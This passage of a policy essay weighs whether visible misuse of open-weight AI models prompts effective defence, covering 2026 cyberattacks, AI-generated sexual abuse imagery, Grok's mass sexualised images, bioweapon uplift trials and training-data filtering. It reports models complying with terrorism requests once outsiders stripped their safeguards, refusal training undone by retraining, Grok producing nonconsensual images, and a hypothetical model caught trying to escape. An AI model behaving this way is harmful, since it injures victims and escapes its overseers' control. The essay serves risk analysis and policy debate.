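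The attacks exploited this gap. The NCSC wrote that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. Some of the weaknesses, such as a forgotten key, are not software flaws, so no vendor can patch them. Someone inside the organisation has to find the key and cancel it. As with WannaCry, the remedies existed before the attacks, and another warning helped only organisations that had the staff and the will to apply them. Chmura predicted in April that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws, and that prediction has held up better than the more dramatic ones.

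### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Shortly before October's surge of disclosures, Lambert argued that the alarm in April had been mistaken, because GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". The release would have increased incidents by accelerating existing trends, but it would not have created a completely new level of risk. He added that warnings about open weights were in effect predictions that events could prove wrong.

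Other evidence supports his view. According to Lawfare, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all its customers that same spring, relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. If so, a model of that ability can reach the public without an immediate disaster. But GPT-5.5 came with monitoring and refusals that OpenAI could adjust, which an open Mythos would have lacked.

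On 30 October, after that month's disclosures, Lambert asked in a post whether he had been wrong. He still largely stood by his argument, but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and that he was not a security expert. He expected the whole industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

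Some critics had told Lambert that nobody serious ever forecast a true disaster. He replied by quoting April statements from Wiblin, Anthropic and Mowshowitz, and argued that the public and the government had understood them as a warning about a weapon. Wiblin's statements support Lambert, but Anthropic's were more careful, and Lambert himself considered Mowshowitz's fairly reasonable.

He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone with a working attack on Firefox, such as the one Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, still has to get people to visit a malicious page and then use the stolen files. In July, Saxe had given a reason to expect these remaining steps to offer less protection. No single task holds back most of the criminal economy, he wrote, but private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. Irregular's tests offer some support for Saxe, since GLM-5.3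 could sometimes carry an attack through several dependent stages, though it failed to complete 10 of the 13 scenarios.

The NCSC's November findings partly support both sides. It described attackers exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, which is close to the acceleration Lambert predicted. But it dated the rise to September, so attacks were already increasing when he wrote that little had changed. A month without public evidence was too short to conclude much from.

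A larger difficulty is that defenders had time to prepare before GLM-5.3's weights came out in September. By then, Glasswing's participants had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months, and Mozilla, for one, had already fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had the model while those flaws were still open. The relatively limited harm seen after GLM-5.3's release may mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, or that defenders used the delay well. Nobody can tell which from the autumn's events, because no model of that strength was published before the repairs began.

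## Whether visible harm leads to effective action

The autumn 2026 attacks are too recent, and have too many possible causes, to show whether seeing misuse makes people act against it (premise 4). AI-generated sexual images provide a longer record. People have used open-weight image generators to make sexual images of real adults and of children since 2022, and outsiders have documented the abuse almost from the start.

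### Stable Diffusion and its training data

On 22 August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It came with a filter for sexual content, which users could switch off.

Stable Diffusion was trained on images from LAION-5B, a public list of almost six billion links to captioned web images compiled by the German non-profit LAION. Ten months before the model's release, *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) warned that a smaller LAION collection contained pornography and explicit material about rape.

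Evidence of abuse appeared within seven months of the release. The British government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) dates the first discovery to March 2023, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse imagery online, came across a guide to making such images with a mainstream AI model, which was circulating widely on dark-web forums. In May the charity found a second guide, on training models with existing abuse images. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), its analysts saw the first AI-made images that spring, and it published its first report on them in October. By then the analysts had counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one forum in a month and judged almost 3,000 of them criminal under British law.

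This is close to what supporters of early exposure expect. Offenders had adopted an early, fairly weak model, and a competent organisation noticed and told the public. Casper reports the IWF's observation that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, without content moderation.

Before the IWF found the guides, Stability AI had filtered sexual images out of the training data for its second version, published in November 2022. Users complained, and within weeks the company released another version with a looser filter. The first version's weights stayed in circulation throughout.

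In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected links to child abuse images in the training data set LAION-5B (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. LAION withdrew the data set immediately and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The cleaned version helps developers who train new models on it, but it doesn't change models already trained on the old data.

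Thiel could make this discovery because LAION had published its data. He did not have to wait for anyone to misuse a model, which is a good argument for open training data.

### The laws

In Britain, making sexual images of children was already a crime when Stable Diffusion came out, even if they weren't real photographs. New laws have mostly dealt with fake images of adults, with websites and with the tools.

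Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) describes three British laws that cover intimate deepfakes. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes). A 2025 act made it a crime to create such a fake of an adult or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then banned the supply of "nudification" tools, which edit pictures of real people to make them appear naked, and required platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report.

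The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also covers AI models that people have adapted to produce child abuse images. Previously, it was illegal to possess the images but not the models. The act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating these images, which can be a program, a file or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. A website operator that unknowingly stores such a model avoids liability only by removing it promptly on finding out. The factsheet says that the offence will not criminalise AI developers, so it would not stop a company from publishing a general-purpose model that offenders could easily adapt.

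The act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold these generators for testing. Previously, anyone who tested whether a model could make abuse images risked committing the crime they were trying to prevent. Testing could have revealed this danger more safely, but British law hindered it for three years.

In the United States, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-made, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a request. It does not restrict models or tools.

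The table counts from March 2023, when the IWF found the first guide.

| Measure | Date | Months since March 2023 | Whom or what it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION withdraws its data set | December 2023 | 9 | Future models |
| LAION publishes a cleaned version | August 2024 | 17 | Future models |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act signed | May 2025 | 26 | People who publish images |
| British offence of creating intimate deepfakes of adults takes effect | February 2026 | 35 | People who make images |
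| British ban on child abuse image generators passed | April 2026 | 37 | People who adapt, hold or supply models |
| US 48-hour removal duty begins | May 2026 | 38 | Platforms |
| EU ban on nudification tools takes effect | December 2026 | 45 | Nudification tools |

Counting from March 2023 understates the delay for images of adults. Researchers had documented the Telegram bot that digitally undressed women in photographs in 2020, more than five years before creating such images became an offence in Britain.

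A law that has passed may also not yet be in force. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some parts of the act took effect on 29 June. In late August the official text still listed no start date for the ban on child abuse image generators, although DWF had listed offences on "image generators" among those in force. DWF may have meant nudification tools, on which the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance in October.

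### Did the harm fall?

The IWF's counts show no sign of a lasting fall. According to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which implies that still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

That fall did not last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. These figures cover only still images (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році*, 2026), so they can't be compared with the total of 8,029.

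The charity counts what its analysts find, so its figures could rise because they search harder or because offenders move to sites that are easier to search. But two other measures also rose. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed someone had faked images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may not have involved AI.

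These figures show how slowly protection came. The 13 videos in 2024 were a visible warning of a new kind of abuse while its scale was still very small. The number grew more than 260-fold the following year, while the British ban on abuse image generators was still going through Parliament. The figures can't show that the laws failed, because the counts for 2026 stop in June, before the ban could have had much effect, and the numbers might have risen faster without the earlier measures.

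Websites can act faster than legislatures, but their measures can be just as easy to get around. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. By July, 404 Media had found that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

### Grok

Grok is a hosted chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. According to Newswav, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter photos of real people. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and other users began asking for pictures of women and children with their clothes removed.

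*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. It estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children and put the number at just over three million.

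The centre also found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes them as "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. This overstates the finding, because the centre counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, and some of these may not have met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

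Outsiders noticed the sexualized images within days. Fatimah (2026) covered the story on 3 January in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. By then, a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". Two days later, AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 images. X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, which cut the number of images considerably. About a week later, 16 days after the feature's launch, X said it would stop its Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing.

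Nobody could have done the same for Stable Diffusion, in 16 days or later. But a hosted model caused this harm, on a scale not seen in public before. Conger and colleagues compare it with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and single images are not equivalent, and nobody can count what people make privately with downloaded models. Still, hosting a model clearly does not prevent abuse if the provider releases it with weak safeguards.

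The speed of discovery had less to do with hosting than with the fact that Grok's account posted its pictures publicly, where anyone could count them. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could keep making sexual content in private, and Indicator reports that the IWF had traced sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 to the app. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The provider greatly reduced publicly visible abuse, but it is much less clear what happened to abuse in private.

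### Focusing events

Political scientists have long studied why some disasters change policy and others do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described "potential focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare. They do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of them at about the same time.

One of his cases was the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled some 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident, requiring tankers to have double hulls. The spill gave lawmakers a reason to settle a dispute over existing proposals.

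Birkland also found that events matter more when an organised group is ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation after American earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes, which had less effect on national policy. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), he distinguished changing a policy from learning what went wrong, since a government can pass a law after a disaster without dealing with its cause.

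The abuse of Stable Diffusion was a poor focusing event. It grew over months in places that few people visit, and its victims were scattered. The Grok affair fits Birkland's description much better, and governments reacted faster. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States all started investigations within about three weeks.

Britain's Parliament had voted in June 2025 to make creating intimate deepfakes an offence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*, but the offence had not yet taken effect. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, a day after X's second set of restrictions, and the offence took effect on 6 February. The government may have planned that date anyway, but the timing fits Birkland's account, in which an event speeds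 up a measure that is already waiting.

Regulators were slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation of X in January and still had not decided by mid-October whether the company had broken the law. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

According to Birkland's work, the events that prompt governments to act are usually large, sudden and shocking. Supporters of early exposure hope that the misuse it reveals will do little damage, but misuse mild enough to be tolerable as a warning may not prompt anyone to act.

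### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about AI catastrophes have argued over a similar question. They call a harmful event of limited size a "warning shot" if it reveals a larger danger in time to act.

Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that visible harm would lead to effective action. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he noted that Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, but governments had not agreed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Few people profit from that research, whereas a great deal of money depends on AI, so Soares thought AI would be harder to restrict.

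Covid is an imperfect comparison because people disagree about whether it began in a laboratory, so many officials never saw it as a warning about experiments. The US government did order a pause in its funding of such research in May 2025. That counts a little against Soares, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began, and a response that slow would be of little use against AI models that improve every few months.

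Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, was more hopeful in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts. He expected AI to improve gradually enough for problems to show up early. He also expected developers to fix those problems properly instead of hiding the symptoms, because a catastrophe would hurt developers as much as anyone else. This reasoning is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because misuse may hurt the developer very little, as when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate.

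Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also expect visible harm to provoke a strong reaction. They warn that the dangers of open-weight models may become clear only after a major misuse, which "could quickly turn public opinion and endanger openness itself". If they are right, supporters of open release should be wary of relying on visible harm to prompt better defences, because the public might demand a ban on open weights instead.

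People sometimes fail to act on harm they can see because they have grown used to it. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how this happened at NASA. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Because each shuttle came home safely, engineers and managers gradually came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed completely and seven astronauts died. The lack of observed misuse of GPT-2 reassured OpenAI in a similar way, though no disaster followed in that case.

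Victims may also lack the power to get a response. In 2023 a classmate made fake nude pictures of a 14-year-old girl in Texas and spread them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get them removed but succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Cruz later sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Most victims do not have a senator's help, and the children in the IWF's images can't campaign for themselves. Public opinion is not the main obstacle, at least in Britain. In a March 2026 poll published by the IWF, 82% of adults there wanted the government to require AI systems to be safe by design.

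Responsibility is harder to assign for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. One corporate group built Grok, ran it and published the results. With Stable Diffusion, LAION assembled the image links, several organisations developed the model, outsiders adapted it, other sites stored the adapted versions and offenders made the images, so each party could blame another. The autumn attacks raise the same problem.

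People can disagree about what an event means even when they know its cause. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrated this in *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024) with an imagined company that catches its own model trying to escape. Some staff are alarmed, but others explain the attempt away, and the company fears falling behind its rivals, so it keeps using the model. Laboratories had real warnings of this kind before the break-in at Hugging Face.

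### What governments did about open-weight models in late 2026

The autumn attacks were sudden enough to draw wide attention, and politicians in several countries were already working on AI. By early December these politicians had proposed many measures on advanced models, but few would make it harder for criminals to misuse published weights.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, from The Record, the chairmen found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive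 infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

Those steps would reduce the dependence on Chinese suppliers that worries Saxe, but they would not stop a ransomware gang from downloading GLM-5.3. If American companies responded by publishing equally capable models, attackers would have more to choose from.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that one stated aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

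The exemption exists partly because nobody can recall published weights. Simplified licensing could still give officials a chance to stop a dangerous release, depending on how they use it. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days later.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable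 for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Approval before release suits open-weight models better than controls afterwards. But the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China, and an American regulator could do little to stop a Chinese company from releasing models there. The regulator could restrict American hosting companies and government use, which would inconvenience some attackers and some defenders.

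These proposals would also take time to come into force. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. In 2026, open-weight models were taking four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones.

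## Biological weapons and other harms that may not start small

A law that takes three years can still help against a harm that grows over many years, as AI-made sexual images have, but it does little about a harm whose first serious case is a disaster. Early exposure works only if the misuse people see resembles the worse misuse that would follow (premise 3) and society can withstand the early cases. Both conditions are hardest to meet for biological weapons.

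### What makes a small harm instructive

Defenders are most likely to learn from early misuse at a bearable level of harm when four conditions hold. First, many people attempt the misuse, so there is plenty to observe. Second, the damage grows gradually as models improve, so misuse causes small harms before large ones. Third, defenders can see failed attempts, which do almost no harm and can reveal as much as successful ones. Fourth, a defence built against the early cases still works against stronger models.

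| Condition | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many attempts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Damage grows gradually | Mostly | Usually, but one attack can spread worldwide | Not if the disease is contagious |
| Failures are visible | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Defence carries over | Partly | Partly | Partly, if it works against many diseases |

Fraud comes closest to meeting all four. A fraudster has to contact the victim, so even a failed attempt leaves a message or a call that somebody can report. Losses build up one victim at a time. A bank's delay on large transfers works however convincing the caller's voice is, at least until fraudsters find a story that persuades victims to wait.

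Ordinary cyberattacks are also fairly easy to detect early, since networks keep logs and the autumn attacks were noisy. But a single attack can do enormous damage if it spreads widely, as NotPetya did. Basic precautions such as cancelling forgotten access keys help whichever model an attacker uses, though they help less if the model can find unknown flaws.

A contagious disease has no comparable middle range of harm. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, but if the average is above one, it keeps growing until something stops it. One attempted attack may therefore hurt almost nobody while a slightly more competent one hurts millions. A failed attempt may never become known to anyone except the people involved. Broad defences, such as cleaner indoor air or checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would work against many diseases, but governments can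 build those without waiting for an attack.

Biological attacks can start small. In October 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters greatly influenced President Bush and his war cabinet, according to the September 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. But anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so the attack was a poor guide to what a contagious agent would do.

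### Why quiet years prove little

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity.

Investigators can estimate all three for hacking, because incidents happen every day. People attempt biological attacks so rarely that a new model could make success ten times as likely, and there would be no incident to study until someone tried.

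As an invented example, suppose experts disagree about an open-weight model. Half think there is now a 1% chance each year of a deadly biological attack, and half think the chance is 10%. The probability of three years without an attack is 97% on the first view (0.99³) and 73% on the second (0.9³), so after three such years an observer who began at 50:50 should favour the first by only 57:43. Several generations of models would have been released by then. Lambert could fairly ask why so little hacking had followed the release of GLM-5.3, but a similar absence of biological attacks would be almost no evidence about the risk of a pandemic.

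Terrorists' use of AI can also stay hidden for a long time. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) describes interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026 in which former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier.

### What terrorists do with AI

Sceptics expect most terrorist misuse of AI to be mundane. Andrew Glazzard and two colleagues argued in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel that many feared threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Misuse that developed this way would be easier to expose early, because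 small cases would come before larger ones.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, replied to the sceptics in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel. He agreed with most of their reasoning but pointed out that an open-weight model without safeguards, run on private hardware, is just the sort of cheap and adaptable tool they describe.

Hadley also reported the first results of a test of how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. His organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers would have helped someone build a weapon or plan a mass killing more than a web search could. The models refused outright 57% of the time.

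Among models with their safeguards in place, neither open nor closed models did consistently better. Anthropic's hosted Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best. Two open-weight models whose safeguards outsiders had removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The test used single questions with no follow-up and covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Hadley regards the figures as lower bounds because a real user could keep asking. But the figures measure what models will write, and a dangerous answer may not enable the reader to carry out an attack.

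His organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help. So some terrorist misuse has come to light in separate, limited cases, as supporters of early exposure would expect. Those cases may help police recognise the next conventional plot, but they are weak evidence about whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

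In October a group including Casper and Juelich tried to describe the first large case in advance. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions. To count as major under its definition, an event must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. Casper explained the thinking behind the paper to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. Casper expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

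That prediction rules out little beyond an attack with a well-protected hosted model, so it does little to help choose between hosting and publishing. Casper hopes the paper will help prevent a first attack or, failing that, speed up an informed response that prevents a second. By then, the first attack would already have done far more harm than the minor incidents that early exposure is supposed to involve.

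### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to quantify the trade-off for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that level of ability in Claude Opus 4, a hosted model.

Greenblatt estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only hosted models with good safeguards had the ability. This is an average, since in most years nobody would die, but there would be a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed around 30 million people. He put this chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An added chance of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3%, or some allowance for worse pandemics. The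 risk would continue each year until defences improved, because nobody could recall the weights.

He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights were that large.

He still thought the benefits of release probably outweighed the deaths, because he was more worried about future AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Open weights might reduce that danger by letting outside researchers retrain models and study their internals, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. On his figures, open weights would have to reduce those expected deaths by only about one part in 16,000 to offset a year of deaths from biological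 attacks.

So the conclusion depends heavily on the 20%. Someone who thinks an AI takeover very unlikely could accept every other number and still oppose release. Greenblatt said the case would be much weaker if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. He did not campaign for release, but he advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against releasing models at this level of ability. He expected open weights to do more harm than good once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. He thought, with less confidence, that the same was probably true of models that could speed up the development of new biological weapons.

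The most uncertain input is the number of even slightly competent people who would try. Critics pointed to a contest in which Bruce Schneier invited ideas for terrorist plots that would do great damage at little cost. People sent in many ideas, but terrorists seldom attempt anything like them. Greenblatt agreed that the rarity of attempts lowers the risk substantially, but his estimate holds even if there are only a few. Another critic thought his 0.1% was too low.

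He also feared that heavy publicity for an early attack might inspire others, as seems to happen with mass shootings. This is a serious problem for early exposure, because the incident that is supposed to alert defenders could also inspire new attackers, and those who already have the weights could act at once.

Other critics questioned the benefits, having found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open-weight models of the time rather than small ones. If that is generally true, developers could publish small models, offer large ones only as hosted services, and preserve most of the research value until small models became dangerous too. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites independent safety research on the large model DeepSeek R1, so publishing large models has some value.

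The open-weight models of late 2026 may already have passed the level Greenblatt discussed. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came after Opus 4, at hacking, though it may not match it in biology. If these models have passed that level, the absence of a catastrophe so far is consistent with his view, since he would have expected almost any single year to pass without one.

### Trials with novices

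Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skills as well as knowledge. People usually learn those skills by practice, so a model can score highly on biology questions without being much use to a beginner.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked on tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

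Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real project harder.

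*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in November. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials. Only 12 of them had succeeded, and a lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped the rest. The notebooks showed that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Bad advice from the models probably explains part of the failure, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

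AI helps novices much more when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better on their own than when a novice directed them.

Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 models gave beginners modest help in the laboratory and that newer ones probably give more. Trials like this can provide a warning without an attack, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after their last session, which is about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

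### Testing a model before its weights are public

A developer can look for dangerous capabilities faster by retraining its own model as an attacker would. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained version still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

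This kind of worst-case testing depends on the developer's skill, because someone with better data or methods may later draw more capability from the same weights. It also depends on which baseline the developer accepts as safe.

Governments can test models too. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3, a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. According to Hadley's article in CTC Sentinel, British and American government testers published an assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits. The public therefore had a warning four days before Moonshot published the weights, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

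According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that its investigators had asked four hosted chatbots to plan terrorist attacks and had got workable plans from each of them: Grok, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. The investigators exposed this failure of safeguards without anyone being harmed.

Some proposals call for estimating the cost of disasters that have never happened. The US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to do the same for the most severe AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) sets out a procedure in which some people write detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, and officials combine the results. Because there are so few past cases to check them against, these estimates would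 rest largely on judgement, as Greenblatt's do, but they would give officials a figure to debate before anyone was hurt.

### Filtering the training data

Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, while filtering is meant to prevent the danger by removing material on subjects such as dangerous viruses from the data before training. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in its weights, where users can get at it by undoing the refusal. A filtered model has less of that knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject.

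Filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in a joint study with EleutherAI and Oxford University, filtering was more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as protections added after training, and did not significantly reduce the model's general performance. But the protections used for comparison are weak, and attackers can undo them within minutes using a few dozen examples. Casper, who also put the benefit of filtering at about tenfold, said in his 2025 talk that current techniques could withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of harmful retraining, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

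Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues found that removing an entire field of science gives more lasting protection than removing a narrow topic or trying to filter out a habit such as rudeness. Studies have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological dangers this way, but OpenAI researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering may be of little use against hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

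One good filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Legitimate biologists would lose some of the model's help. Filtering also cannot stop a user from giving the model a document on a filtered subject and asking it to explain.

Greenblatt thought that companies publishing models near his threshold should at least filter virology out of the training data and press for better checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A developer has to choose what to filter before training starts, months before anyone outside the company can misuse the model. If abuse after release reveals a subject that the filter missed, the developer can remove it only from the next model's data.
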